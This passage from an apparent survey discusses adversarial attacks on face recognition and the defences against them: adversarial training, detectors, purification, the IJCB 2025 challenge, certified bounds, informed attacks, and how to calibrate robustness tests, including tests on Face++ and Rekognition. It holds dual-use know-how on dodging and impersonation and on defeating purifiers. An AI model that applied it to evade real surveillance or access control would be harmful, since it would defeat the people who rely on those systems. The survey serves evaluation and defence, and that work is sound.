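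*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains face networks to resist semantic edits, which change a person's apparent age, pose or lighting instead of adding noise. The paper's attack, BoundStyle, makes these edits by altering the internal code of an image generator. The defence sums three triplet losses, computed on clean pictures, pictures edited by BoundStyle, and edited pictures with pixel noise added. Training uses 3 attack steps instead of the full attack's 30 to save time, but each network still took four days to train on eight graphics processors.

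The table shows the share of genuine pairs that a ResNet still matched after a white-box attack on one of the two pictures. StyleAT's training did not include DiffPrivate, an attack from another team.

| Attack | LFW, no defence | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, no defence | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BoundStyle, weak | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
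| BoundStyle, medium | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, strongest | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, strongest | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

StyleAT helped most against moderate edits. The strongest edits are a stress test, since people also became much worse at matching the edited faces.

The first row shows no loss of clean accuracy, but the LFW test is too small to detect a slight one. It has 216 pairs, so the apparent gain from 99.1% to 99.5% is a difference of one pair. The threshold also allowed a false match rate of 1%, and a loss might appear at the much stricter thresholds used for access control.

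### FaceSec's test of a defence against wearable attacks

Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) is adversarial training for objects worn on the face. In each round, it searches for a damaging place to put a rectangle on the training picture, then fills the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. In earlier work, DOA improved one network's robustness to adversarial spectacle frames by 80%.

In *FaceSec*, Tong, Chen and colleagues retrained five networks with DOA and tried to dodge recognition by digitally adding spectacle frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask with a coarse colour grid. Before retraining, each attack succeeded at least 94% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

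The mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained networks. The retrained VGGFace was more than 70% accurate against frames and stickers but very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, the mask's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, while frames and stickers remained considerably more effective. Testing DOA only with spectacle frames, or on only one network, would therefore have given a misleading result.

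These networks were classifiers for 100 known people, so the figures are not success rates for a system with a gallery and a threshold. DOA did little against the semantic edits in Shapira and colleagues' tests either. Against the strongest version of BoundStyle, the ResNet trained with DOA matched 35.4% of LFW pairs, fewer than the ResNet with no defence.

### Detecting perturbed pictures

A detector is a separate network that classifies each picture as clean or perturbed. The system's owner can add one without retraining the embedding network, but it will wrongly flag some clean pictures.

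Rejecting flagged pictures works well against an impostor, who stays locked out. But it helps a dodger, who wants the system to find no match, because a rejected picture is never matched. In a search, detection therefore helps only if somebody investigates the flagged pictures. Shapira and colleagues add that many people innocently edit their pictures, for example with beauty filters, so rejecting every edited picture would inconvenience genuine users.

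*FaceGuard* (2020) detects adversarial faces and repairs them. Its detector learns a tight boundary around real faces. A second network, the purifier, estimates the perturbation so the system can remove it. The detector also helps train the purifier by checking whether the repaired image looks like a real face.

### Removing the perturbation

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so changes of +ε and −ε partly cancel. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stronger form of blurring called IWMF. It replaces all nine values in a random 3 by 3 pixel square with their average, and repeats this thousands of times with overlapping squares.

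Generative reconstruction redraws the face. DiffPure, the best-known method, adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. IWMF-Diff, the second method from Wang, Sun and colleagues, applies their filter before adding the noise.

All three were tested with an InsightFace network, and the white-box attack had a perturbation budget of about 8 out of 255. The table gives results at one fixed threshold.

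| Defence | Genuine pictures rejected | White-box impersonations accepted | Transferred impersonations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 100% | 95.0% |
| DiffPure | 0.38% | 69.4% | 94.8% |
| IWMF | 0.78% | 64.6% | 43.3% |
| IWMF-Diff | 1.44% | 8.6% | 44.3% |

DiffPure had almost no effect on the transfer attack. Its figure for the same attack in the main comparison was 41.7%, but Wang, Sun and colleagues had raised the similarity threshold there from 0.61 to 0.71, and the system rejected 5% of genuine pictures. They attribute most of DiffPure's protection to the higher threshold. A fair test of any filter has to include the undefended system at the same false rejection rate.

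Diffusion is also slower than IWMF. It took 3.4 seconds for one picture and over seven minutes for 500, while IWMF took about 0.4 seconds in both cases.

Purification works much better against fine noise than against smooth changes. An edit that makes a face look older, for example, leaves little fine noise to remove. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, DiffPure raised accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 percentage points but lowered it under BoundStyle by up to 6.0. Ordinary filters raised accuracy under BoundStyle by at most 6.0 points.

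### The IJCB 2025 challenge

The International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) held a public comparison of defences in 2025. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks. In the detection track, teams had to separate clean pictures from perturbed ones. In the resilience track, they had to recognise people despite the perturbations.

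The organisers supplied training pictures from CelebA and LFW, along with versions perturbed by ten attacks. Most of the attacks were gradient methods, including MI-FGSM and DI, and one was an evolutionary search. The organisers generated the perturbations using an ArcFace network as a surrogate for the teams' unknown systems.

The private test set had 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people, in good-quality pictures similar to visa photographs. The organisers made 44,000 dodging attacks with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two of them:

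- **Grid Occlusion** draws a grid of black lines over the face.
- **Most Significant Bit** corrupts the part of each pixel value that affects it most, leaving visible artefacts.
- **SI-FGSM** averages gradients over scaled copies of the picture to improve transfer.
- **PI-FGSM** concentrates the noise in small patches.

Only three of the test attacks were new, because PI-FGSM was also among the ten training attacks, although the organisers at one point call the whole test set unseen.

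#### Detection results

The organisers ranked each entry on four measures and added up the ranks. As in liveness tests, APCER measures missed attacks and BPCER measures false alarms. The F1 score combines the share of perturbed pictures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector gives a random perturbed picture a higher attack score than a random clean one.

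| Entry | APCER | BPCER | F1 | AUC | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.967 | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.860 | 0.9992 | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.950 | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.871 | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.4661 | 16 |

BioLab won with a small network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, then added up their scores. At an office door with 2,000 entries a day, BioLab's detector would raise about 70 false alarms a day, compared with about 9 for Team-Roma's. SaeidUCC's detector classified every picture as clean.

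The better detectors generalized almost perfectly to the new gradient attack and to the corrupted bits. Grid Occlusion was harder to detect. Team-Roma's AUC fell to 0.773 on it, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai entries stayed above 0.93.

This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. SI-FGSM closely resembles several of the training attacks, and the organisers say they used the same surrogate network throughout, so a detector could have learned to recognise traces of that network. Grid Occlusion is less worrying than its score suggests, because anyone looking at the picture would see the black lines. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

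#### Resilience results

The resilience score is (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate). The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine pairs as often as it accepts false ones. Team-Roma used FaceNet with a Gaussian blur and won with 0.512. Gradient Ascent's better entry, which restored each picture with a second network before recognition, scored 0.424. SaeidUCC's adversarially trained network scored 0.239.

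| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER on clean pictures | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging success: Grid Occlusion | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging success: Most Significant Bit | 81.8% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Dodging success: PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging success: SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation success: PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
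| Impersonation success: SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur for much of Team-Roma's success against gradient attacks, but they give no result for the same network without it. The choice of network may have contributed as much as the blur, because FaceNet differs a good deal from the ArcFace surrogate, and other studies found that perturbations transfer poorly between the two.

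We can conclude little about adversarial training in general from SaeidUCC's result. The network had an EER of 39% on clean pictures, which is not far from guessing, and SI-FGSM hardly made it worse.

The organisers also conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation across all teams. Their figures for the two gradient attacks support this for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent but not for SaeidUCC.

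### Agreement between networks or frames

A system can pass each picture through two different embedding networks. At a door, it would accept a visitor only if both networks find a match, so an impostor has to fool both. In a search for a suspect, it would report a match from either network, so someone avoiding recognition has to evade both. If each network fails to match 1% of genuine users, the door system could reject up to 2% of them. Reporting a match from either network could double the false matches in a search.

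The second network should have a different architecture from the first, because two networks with the same architecture would probably be fooled by the same attack. Tong and colleagues attacked a FaceNet classifier with stickers built on surrogate networks. The stickers succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the target's architecture, but only 1% when the attacker knew only its training data.

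A second network gives less protection against an attacker who expects it. Zhou and colleagues attacked many surrogate copies at once, which makes a perturbation much more likely to fool an unfamiliar network. Feinman and colleagues used disagreement between networks to detect perturbed pictures, but Wang, Sun and colleagues caution that attackers can counter such detectors too.

A system that uses video must also choose how to combine results across frames. ArcFace still recognised the wearers of Kaznacheev and colleagues' forehead patch in about a third of frames, so a search that accepts any matching frame would probably identify them, while one that requires a majority of frames to match would not. For door access, a majority vote is safer, because accepting any matching frame gives an impostor hundreds of chances. These are inferences from attack results, since none of these studies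 tested such a rule as a defence.

### Formal robustness bounds

A formal bound covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including ones nobody has invented. One approach uses a Lipschitz constant *K*, which limits how fast the similarity score *s* can change:

|*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)| ≤ *K* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖₂

If a genuine picture scores *m* above the threshold, no perturbation shorter than *m*/*K* can make the system reject it. If *m* is 0.30, *K* is 100 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers perturbations shorter than 0.003, which is less than a change of 1/255 in a single colour value.

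Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, explain that computing *K* exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, and so impractical for large ones. Approximating it around a single image often takes minutes. Other formal methods often return "unknown" or can't handle recent face networks.

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common decision. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share *p* of noisy copies give that decision, no perturbation shorter than

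*r* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. As *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains, the method abstains if *p* is below 0.5.

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Changing all 37,632 values of an aligned crop by 8 out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, about ten times the radius that the guarantee covers. A perturbation of length 0.58 spread evenly over the crop changes each value by less than 1 out of 255. More noise can extend the radius, but it makes faces harder to recognise.

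According to *LipNeXt* (2026), a smoothing certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per picture. The certificate is also statistical, and existing methods wrongly certify up to about 0.1% of pictures. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extends smoothing from class labels to embeddings of length 1, the kind that face recognition uses, but tests it on images other than faces.

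Paik and colleagues have built a face recognition model with a certified bound, according to *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025). Such a bound limits the effect of small perturbations to an existing picture. It doesn't cover a newly generated face, and a spectacle frame or a patch usually changes the picture far too much for the bound to apply.

### Attacking a defence with knowledge of it

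An owner has to choose a defence before the attack arrives, and an attacker who learns what it is can design around it. If *D* is a purifier, an informed impersonator looks for

minimise over δ: ‖*F*(*D*(*x* + δ)) − *F*(*x*ᵥ)‖

where *x*ᵥ is the victim's picture. The perturbation then has to work after purification. A test that leaves *D* out only measures how well the defence handles attackers who don't know it exists.

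Wang, Sun and colleagues ran both tests with an attacker who had full access to the InsightFace network. The two columns differ only in whether the attack took the defence into account. For this comparison, they set each defence's threshold so that it rejected genuine pictures about as often as it accepted the ordinary attack.

| Defence | Ordinary attack accepted | Informed attack accepted |
|---|---|---|
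| PIN (an autoencoder) | 16.4% | 87.6% |
| DiffPure | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| IWMF | 6.2% | 80.4% |
| IWMF-Diff | 3.2% | 77.4% |

DiffPure went from stopping 95% of attacks to stopping almost none. The paper correctly presents the last row as better resistance, but an impostor who succeeds three times out of four still defeats the system.

The true figures may be worse. In each round, the informed attack purified the picture, worked out how to change the purified version, and applied that change to the unpurified one. An attack that also computed how the purifier responds to changes in each pixel might succeed more often.

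DiffPure accepted only 17.6% of the pictures made with a standard attack that averages over the defence's random choices. An owner who tested only that attack would have thought the defence reasonably safe. An attack described as "adaptive" can still be weak, so a tester should keep trying different versions until further effort stops raising the success rate.

Adversarial training also protects less when the attacker optimises against the defended network, though it still gives some protection. With the strongest DiffPrivate edits on LFW, an undefended RepVGG network matched 38.0% of genuine pairs. With StyleAT, it matched 88.9% when the attacker had optimised against the undefended network and 50.0% when the attacker had optimised against the defended one.

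### Published photographs and live cameras

The order of moves is different when people alter photographs before posting them, because a company can adopt new networks after copying the photographs. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this puts the people altering them at a permanent disadvantage. The published perturbation is fixed, but it has to defeat every network the company later adopts, for as long as the person's face stays recognisable.

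The company can wait for a newer recognition model that these tools don't fool. Fawkes, released in July 2020, did not work against MagFace, published in March 2021. LowKey failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey.

A company that doesn't want to wait can use the protection tool itself, since the public can download it or use it online. The company perturbs a set of celebrity photographs with the tool and trains a network to give the clean and altered versions similar embeddings. In tests on 530 celebrities, networks trained this way identified people despite the perturbations, and they did not have to lose accuracy on clean photographs. Altered pictures were also almost perfectly detectable. If the tool made secret random choices for each user, it might prevent this training, but it would not help against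 a company that waits.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limit this argument to poisoning and say that inference-time attacks favour the attacker. An attacker can bring a new patch to a live camera after the owner has installed a defence. An impostor also needs to succeed only once, and later improvements to the network can't undo the access they gained.

That advantage depends on the attacker being able to learn about the defence. An impostor at least sees whether the door opens, but someone avoiding street cameras may never find out that a patch has stopped working.

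A dodger also loses the advantage if the operator keeps the picture. Police can search stored footage again with a better network, and the dodger can no longer change the perturbation. The same applies when someone posts an altered photograph and a stranger later uses it as a probe. The stranger can blur it, crop it differently or try another network. Shapira and colleagues found that networks trained with StyleAT still recognised faces altered in ways that people might use to protect their privacy.

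The table gives the stage where each defence acts. The defences include liveness checks, query limits and the check on a face's position on the body.

| Defence | Stage | Attack it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Embedding | Perturbations similar to those used in training | Other kinds of perturbation; often lower clean accuracy |
| DOA | Embedding | Some spectacle frames, stickers and masks, depending on the network | Results on one network or object do not carry over to others |
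| Perturbation detector | Before or alongside embedding | Digital perturbations similar to known ones | False alarms; a rejected dodger remains unidentified |
| Blurring or IWMF | Between alignment and embedding | Fine noise | Smooth edits; attackers who optimise through the filter |
| Diffusion purification | Between alignment and embedding | Fine noise from some white-box attacks | Slow; failed against informed attackers |
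| Agreement between networks | Decision | Perturbations built on one surrogate | Attacks built on several surrogates |
| Combining video frames | Decision | Patches that work in only some frames | The best rule for a search is risky at a door |
| Formal bound | Embedding to decision | Every perturbation below a proven size | The size is usually tiny; patches fall outside it |
| Liveness check | Capture | Prints, screens and masks | A patch on a live face |
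| Hidden scores and query limits | Comparison and decision | Attacks that learn from returned scores | Attacks built entirely on a surrogate |
| Face-and-body position check | Detection | Faces printed on clothing | Crowds; a print held over the face |

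## Running a robustness test and reading its result

A robustness test measures how often a particular attack changes a particular system's decision. Two testers can run the same attack on the same network and get very different success rates if they prepare the pictures differently or use different thresholds. Testers therefore have to make these choices before the attack and report them with the result.

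### Describing the attack

FaceSec, the framework by Tong and colleagues, describes an attack along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Options in FaceSec | Example for an office door |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Small changes to the whole picture; large changes within spectacle frames or stickers; a coarse colour grid on a face mask | Spectacle frames |
| Knowledge | Nothing; the training data; the architecture; both | The architecture |
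| Goal | Dodging or impersonation | Impersonating one named employee |
| Capability | A new perturbation for each picture, or one shared by a batch | One pair of frames for every picture |

Capability can change the result enormously. To make a shared perturbation, Tong and colleagues look for one that works on the hardest picture in the batch:

maximise over δ: min over *i* of ℓ( *S*(*x*ᵢ + *M* · δ), *y*ᵢ )

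Here ℓ is the loss of the classifier *S* on picture *x*ᵢ of person *y*ᵢ, and *M* confines the perturbation to the permitted area. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, which was built on a large ArcFace network. PGD succeeded 96% of the time with a separate perturbation for each picture, but only 3% of the time when 20 pictures shared one. The same change lowered the face mask's success rate less, from 99% to 67%.

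Tong and colleagues conclude that systems with a gallery and a threshold are more vulnerable than classifiers with a fixed list of people. Their figures support this for worn objects. Without any knowledge of the target, spectacle frames succeeded 23% of the time against a VGGFace classifier and 79% against VGGFace with a threshold. But PGD's success rate fell from 40% to 26% in the same comparison, and PGD also did worse against FaceNet with a threshold. A tester should therefore attack the kind of system that the owner uses.

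FaceSec's dimension for attacker knowledge leaves out the front end, the threshold and any defence. The tester should also say whether the attacker knows these, since an attack designed to get past a defence can succeed where an ordinary one fails.

### Rebuilding the system and setting its threshold

The tester next reproduces the deployed front end, because a perturbation fitted to one way of sampling the photograph can fail under another. The test uses the same detector, landmark template, crop and resizing method, and repeats any processing before detection, including compression if the service compresses uploads. When Parlayıcı and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality of altered photographs from 100 to 30, MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 55.9% to 28.7%. The success rate of the attack that concentrates its changes on the face fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

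Each network also has its own scale for input pixel values. In the same study, replacing the scaling in other researchers' code with each network's published scaling changed some results by up to 25 percentage points.

The largest pixel difference between the altered and clean files should not exceed the perturbation budget, and checking this catches many mistakes at this stage. Parlayıcı and colleagues had to shrink some clean photographs to the size of the altered ones. For an attack limited to 16 out of 255, the largest difference was 53 with the wrong resizing filter and exactly 16 with the right one.

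The tester then runs one photograph of each of several hundred labelled people through the deployed front end and sets the threshold from the scores between pairs of photographs. These people should appear nowhere else in the test. The labels matter because an unlabelled collection may contain two photographs of the same person, and such pairs push the threshold up. With 500 people there are 124,750 pairs, but each photograph appears in 499 of them, so the threshold's precision depends on the number of people rather than the number of pairs.

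Parlayıcı and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a small InsightFace network a false match rate of 1% on aligned crops. At that threshold, the network accepted 2.7% of pairs of different people when given whole photographs, and 8.9% when given photographs cropped to the detector's box.

### Clean pictures, random noise and the attack

Before attacking, the tester measures how often the system already fails to match genuine pairs. Each pair should be two different photographs of the same person. Most of the tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues compare an altered photograph with its own clean version. That works for comparing front ends, but it can't reveal ordinary recognition errors, because a clean photograph always matches itself.

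In one failed attack by Croft and colleagues, altered photographs kept a similarity of 0.99 to their own clean versions. Yet the average similarity between a clean photograph and altered photographs of the same person from other occasions was only 0.47. Since the attack had changed almost nothing, a dodger's score in a real search would start at roughly 0.47.

The tester then repeats the measurement with random noise of the same size as the attack. For a budget of 8, this can mean raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 at random, and for a patch it means a random one of the same size. The attack comes last, on the same pictures. An invented test with 1,000 genuine pairs might give these results:

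| Probe | Matched | Face missed | Match failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 970 | 5 | 25 |
| Random noise | 960 | 8 | 32 |
| Attack | 640 | 110 | 250 |

The raw dodging success rate is 36%, but 3% of the clean pictures and 4% of the noisy ones also failed. Subtracting the 4% for noisy pictures leaves about 32 percentage points due to the attack's particular pattern. Tong and colleagues define attack success as one minus accuracy, which counts every ordinary error as a success.

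The table also separates missed faces from failed matches, because a missed face helps only an attacker trying to avoid recognition. An impersonation test needs its own baseline, which is how often the unaltered pictures already match the victim.

A low success rate may only mean that the attack wasn't working. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences in machine learning generally, recommends checking that an attack that takes repeated steps beats one that takes a single step, and that success eventually reaches 100% as the budget grows. If success levels off well before that, the tester should suspect the attack before concluding that the system is robust. The checklist also recommends listing all the attack's settings so that others can repeat the test.

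### Permission and consent

A tester can generally attack their own copy of an open-source system without asking anyone. A commercial service runs on somebody else's computers and serves other customers, so before sending it altered pictures, the tester should read its terms of use and get written permission that covers the kind of attack, the number of queries and what the tester may publish. If the target is a customer's door entry system or app, both the customer and the vendor should agree. Using a separate account with a gallery made for the test keeps altered pictures away from real people's records.

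The people in the pictures also have to consent. A service may keep a submitted picture or the embedding it computes, and the tester can't take these back. Volunteers should know which company will receive their pictures, what it will store and whether they can withdraw later. An impersonation test also needs consent from the person being impersonated. A licence to copy a public photograph does not show that the person in it agreed to this use.

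### Thresholds copied since 2021

Many researchers copy their thresholds instead of calibrating them. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced four such values, one for each network in their main tests, to the July 2021 code for a make-up attack called Adv-Makeup. Ten of the thirteen methods they examined use these values, and the code for seven later methods repeats them to six decimal places. None of the researchers involved explains how the values were calculated.

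The values are meant to give a false match rate of 1%. The table shows the rates Parlayıcı and colleagues measured on 500 clean photographs.

| Network | Copied threshold | Correct threshold, aligned crop | Correct threshold, whole photograph | False matches at the copied threshold, aligned crop | False matches at the copied threshold, whole photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
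| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The copied thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops, but most researchers who use them shrink the whole photograph instead, and then the false match rate is between 2.3% and 5.4%. Whole photographs of different people tend to share backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike, so the threshold needs to be higher.

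Suppose MobileFace gives a similarity of 0.35 for a whole photograph. This counts as a match at the copied threshold of 0.302, but not at the correct threshold of 0.402. With the copied threshold, a successful dodging attempt would be recorded as a failure and a failed impersonation attempt as a success, so the test would understate the success rate of dodging and overstate that of impersonation.

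The photographs in this calibration had no identity labels, so Parlayıcı and colleagues had to assume that each showed a different person. They repeated the calibration with 500 labelled people from another dataset, CelebA-HQ. The copied thresholds gave false match rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops. FaceNet was the only model for which the difference was too small to be sure of.

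They also reran two published impersonation methods. AMT-GAN (2022) copies make-up from a reference picture to push the embedding towards the victim's, and DiffAM (2024) does the same with a diffusion model. The aligned figures for DiffAM in the table are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Method | Threshold | Success, whole photograph | Success, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
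| AMT-GAN | Copied | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| AMT-GAN | Correct | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| DiffAM | Copied | 31.6% | About 26% |
| DiffAM | Correct | 14.7% | About 23% |

Correcting the threshold more than halved both success rates with the whole photograph and removed the apparent harm from alignment. AMT-GAN's remaining loss of 1.3 percentage points is within the margin of error, and DiffAM did better after alignment, almost entirely because of its results on MobileFace. The large front-end losses that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured for dodging therefore don't apply to these two impersonation methods.

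These figures do not directly correct the published ones. DiffAM reports an average success rate of 75.8%, but Parlayıcı and colleagues got only 31.6% with the same copied thresholds. DiffAM's own scoring code gave nearly the same result on their pictures, so the gap arose in generating the pictures rather than scoring them. Part of the gap may come from the choice of make-up reference. Changing only the reference picture raised DiffAM's success rate against IRSE50 from 49% to 81% in one comparison, but averaging over all five reference pictures closed only 15% of the gap.

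Published results for the same method can also differ widely. Two papers report success rates of 77.0% and 53.3% for AMT-GAN against IRSE50, on the same dataset and with the same copied thresholds.

### Why success rates saturate

A success rate counts the pictures on one side of a threshold, so it changes only when pictures cross that threshold. Suppose an attack succeeds when similarity falls below 0.20, and a new front end raises every altered picture's similarity by 0.04. Only pictures that scored between 0.16 and 0.20 change from success to failure. If the attack is weak and nearly all its pictures score around 0.60, the success rate stays near zero. If the attack is very strong and they score around −0.10, the rate stays near 100%, even though the front end raises every score by the same amount in both cases.

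Parlayıcı and colleagues saw this when they varied MI-FGSM's budget. The last column of the table gives the average similarity with the whole photograph minus the average similarity after alignment.

| Budget (out of 255) | Success, whole photograph | Change in success after alignment | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
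| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 points | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

Across the full range of budgets, the largest change in attack success was 8.2 times the smallest, while the ratio for similarity was only 1.34. Someone who tested only at a budget of 8 or 32 could easily conclude that alignment hardly matters.

### The paired cosine shift

The difference in the last column is what Parlayıcı and colleagues call the paired cosine shift. For one altered photograph, let *s*_w be its similarity to the clean version when the front end shrinks the whole photograph, and *s*_d the similarity under the deployed front end. The shift is

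Δcos = *s*_w − *s*_d

A negative shift means the deployed front end leaves the altered picture closer to the person's clean photograph, so a test on whole photographs makes dodging look easier than it is. A positive shift means the reverse.

No threshold appears in this formula. To see why, let τ_w and τ_d be the thresholds for the two front ends. A dodging attack succeeds when its margin, τ − *s*, is positive. Moving from the whole photograph to the deployed front end changes the margin by

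(τ_d − *s*_d) − (τ_w − *s*_w) = (τ_d − τ_w) + (*s*_w − *s*_d)

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself under either front end, so its margin changes only by the difference in thresholds, τ_d − τ_w. This difference doesn't depend on the attack, and subtracting it from the attacked photograph's change in margin leaves the change in similarity, *s*_w − *s*_d.

For example, suppose MobileFace gives an altered picture a similarity of 0.35 when it receives the whole photograph and 0.45 after alignment. With the correct thresholds of 0.402 and 0.288, the margin (threshold minus similarity) falls from 0.052 to −0.162, a change of −0.214. The difference between the thresholds accounts for −0.114 of that change. The remaining −0.100 is the paired cosine shift, which would be the same even if the tester had set both thresholds wrongly.

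The cancellation depends on the tester comparing each picture with its own clean version. If the tester compares it with another photograph of the person instead, the clean similarity may differ between front ends, so the tester has to measure that difference and subtract it too.

The number of people who would escape recognition depends not just on the shift but also on the threshold and how close the scores are to it. A shift of −0.04 might change no decisions on one system and a third of them on another.

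An average shift can also hide opposite effects. For the attack concentrated on the face, the shift averaged −0.063 over three of the older networks but was +0.136 on the fourth, MobileFace, so the average over all four was only −0.013. Parlayıcı and colleagues report that the average shift on three newer networks, −0.142, was 10.7 times as large. Without MobileFace, the ratio is about 2.3. The effect still seems larger on newer networks, but the ratio of 10.7 exaggerates the difference.

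MobileFace shifted in the opposite direction from the other three networks in five of six combinations of attack and dataset. The researchers attribute about half of this anomaly to an unusually large change in how MobileFace scores different people when the front end changes. They could not explain the rest.

### How the correction changes a ranking

TIP-IM moves a photograph's embedding away from its owner's and towards those of other people. It optimises the perturbation on the aligned crop and pastes the result back into the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted before their test that it would do better under the deployed front end than with the whole photograph, the opposite of MI-FGSM. The table compares it with three gradient attacks. DI-FGSM resizes the picture at random during optimisation, and TI-FGSM blurs the gradient.

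| Attack | Dodging success, whole photograph | Dodging success, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |

The usual test, which uses the whole photograph, put TIP-IM at a disadvantage, although it was the only method designed for a realistic front end. TIP-IM came last in that test by more than 42 percentage points, but after alignment it overtook MI-FGSM and came within four points of TI-FGSM.

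The comparison isn't entirely even, because TIP-IM had a budget of 12 and the others 16, but TIP-IM ran for twice as many rounds. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated it with equal budgets and rounds and found a paired cosine shift of +0.184 for TIP-IM and −0.046 for MI-FGSM, so the budget did not cause the reversal. TIP-IM still used more computation, because it tries ten possible targets in each round. The team's settings also differed from those TIP-IM's developers used, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the success rates.

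### Two commercial services

Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted altered photographs to Face++, a commercial service that earlier studies had also used. They compared its results with their own measurements of the same 99 photographs on IR152. The attacks had used neither IR152 nor Face++ as a surrogate.

| Attack | IR152, whole photograph | IR152, aligned crop | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
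| MI-FGSM, optimised through alignment | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% |
| Concentrated on the face | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Concentrated, optimised through alignment | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% |

Someone who tested plain MI-FGSM on whole photographs would have expected protection in 72% of cases, but Face++ failed to match only 13.1%. On average, the results from whole photographs differed from those of Face++ by 31.7 percentage points, while the results from aligned faces differed by 7.2 points.

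The match between 13.0% and 13.1% is partly luck. With 99 photographs, the true rate for Face++ could be from about 7% to 20%. Face++ also uses a different network from IR152, so the gap between 72.0% and 13.1% includes any loss from moving to an unfamiliar network as well as the effect of the front end. The threshold is also uncertain. Parlayıcı and colleagues say in one place that they used the value Face++ documents for a false match rate of 0.1%, at which they measured 1.7%, and in another that they set the threshold to give 1% on their own pairs.

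Comparing two attacks on the same photographs avoids most of these problems, because the service is the same for both. Optimising through alignment raised the success rate on Face++ by 43.4 percentage points for MI-FGSM and 27.3 for the concentrated attack.

Amazon's Rekognition was harder to calibrate because none of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10 on its scale of 0 to 100. Every threshold the team tried, from 10 to 90, was therefore compatible with a false match rate of 1%. At the default threshold of 80, MI-FGSM succeeded 8% of the time and the concentrated attack 18%, compared with 72% and 100% on IR152 with the whole photograph. The aligned test on IR152 gave 13% for MI-FGSM, which was fairly close, but 72% for the concentrated attack. So a realistic front end does not guarantee that a test will accurately predict an attack's success rate on an unfamiliar service.

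The two attacks optimised through alignment succeeded 54% and 74% of the time at the default threshold. Their success rates were 9% and 21% at a threshold of 10, and 65% and 78% at 90. The team did not test 99, the setting for police use, where dodging should be even easier.

Parlayıcı and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They ran many statistical tests without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They compared each probe with at most nine other photographs of the same person and did not search a large gallery. One of the attacks is their own, although the correction lowers its measured success. When they repeated one experiment on a second machine, success rates changed by up to 6.3 percentage points, but the direction of every front-end effect stayed the same.

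### Checking a published success rate

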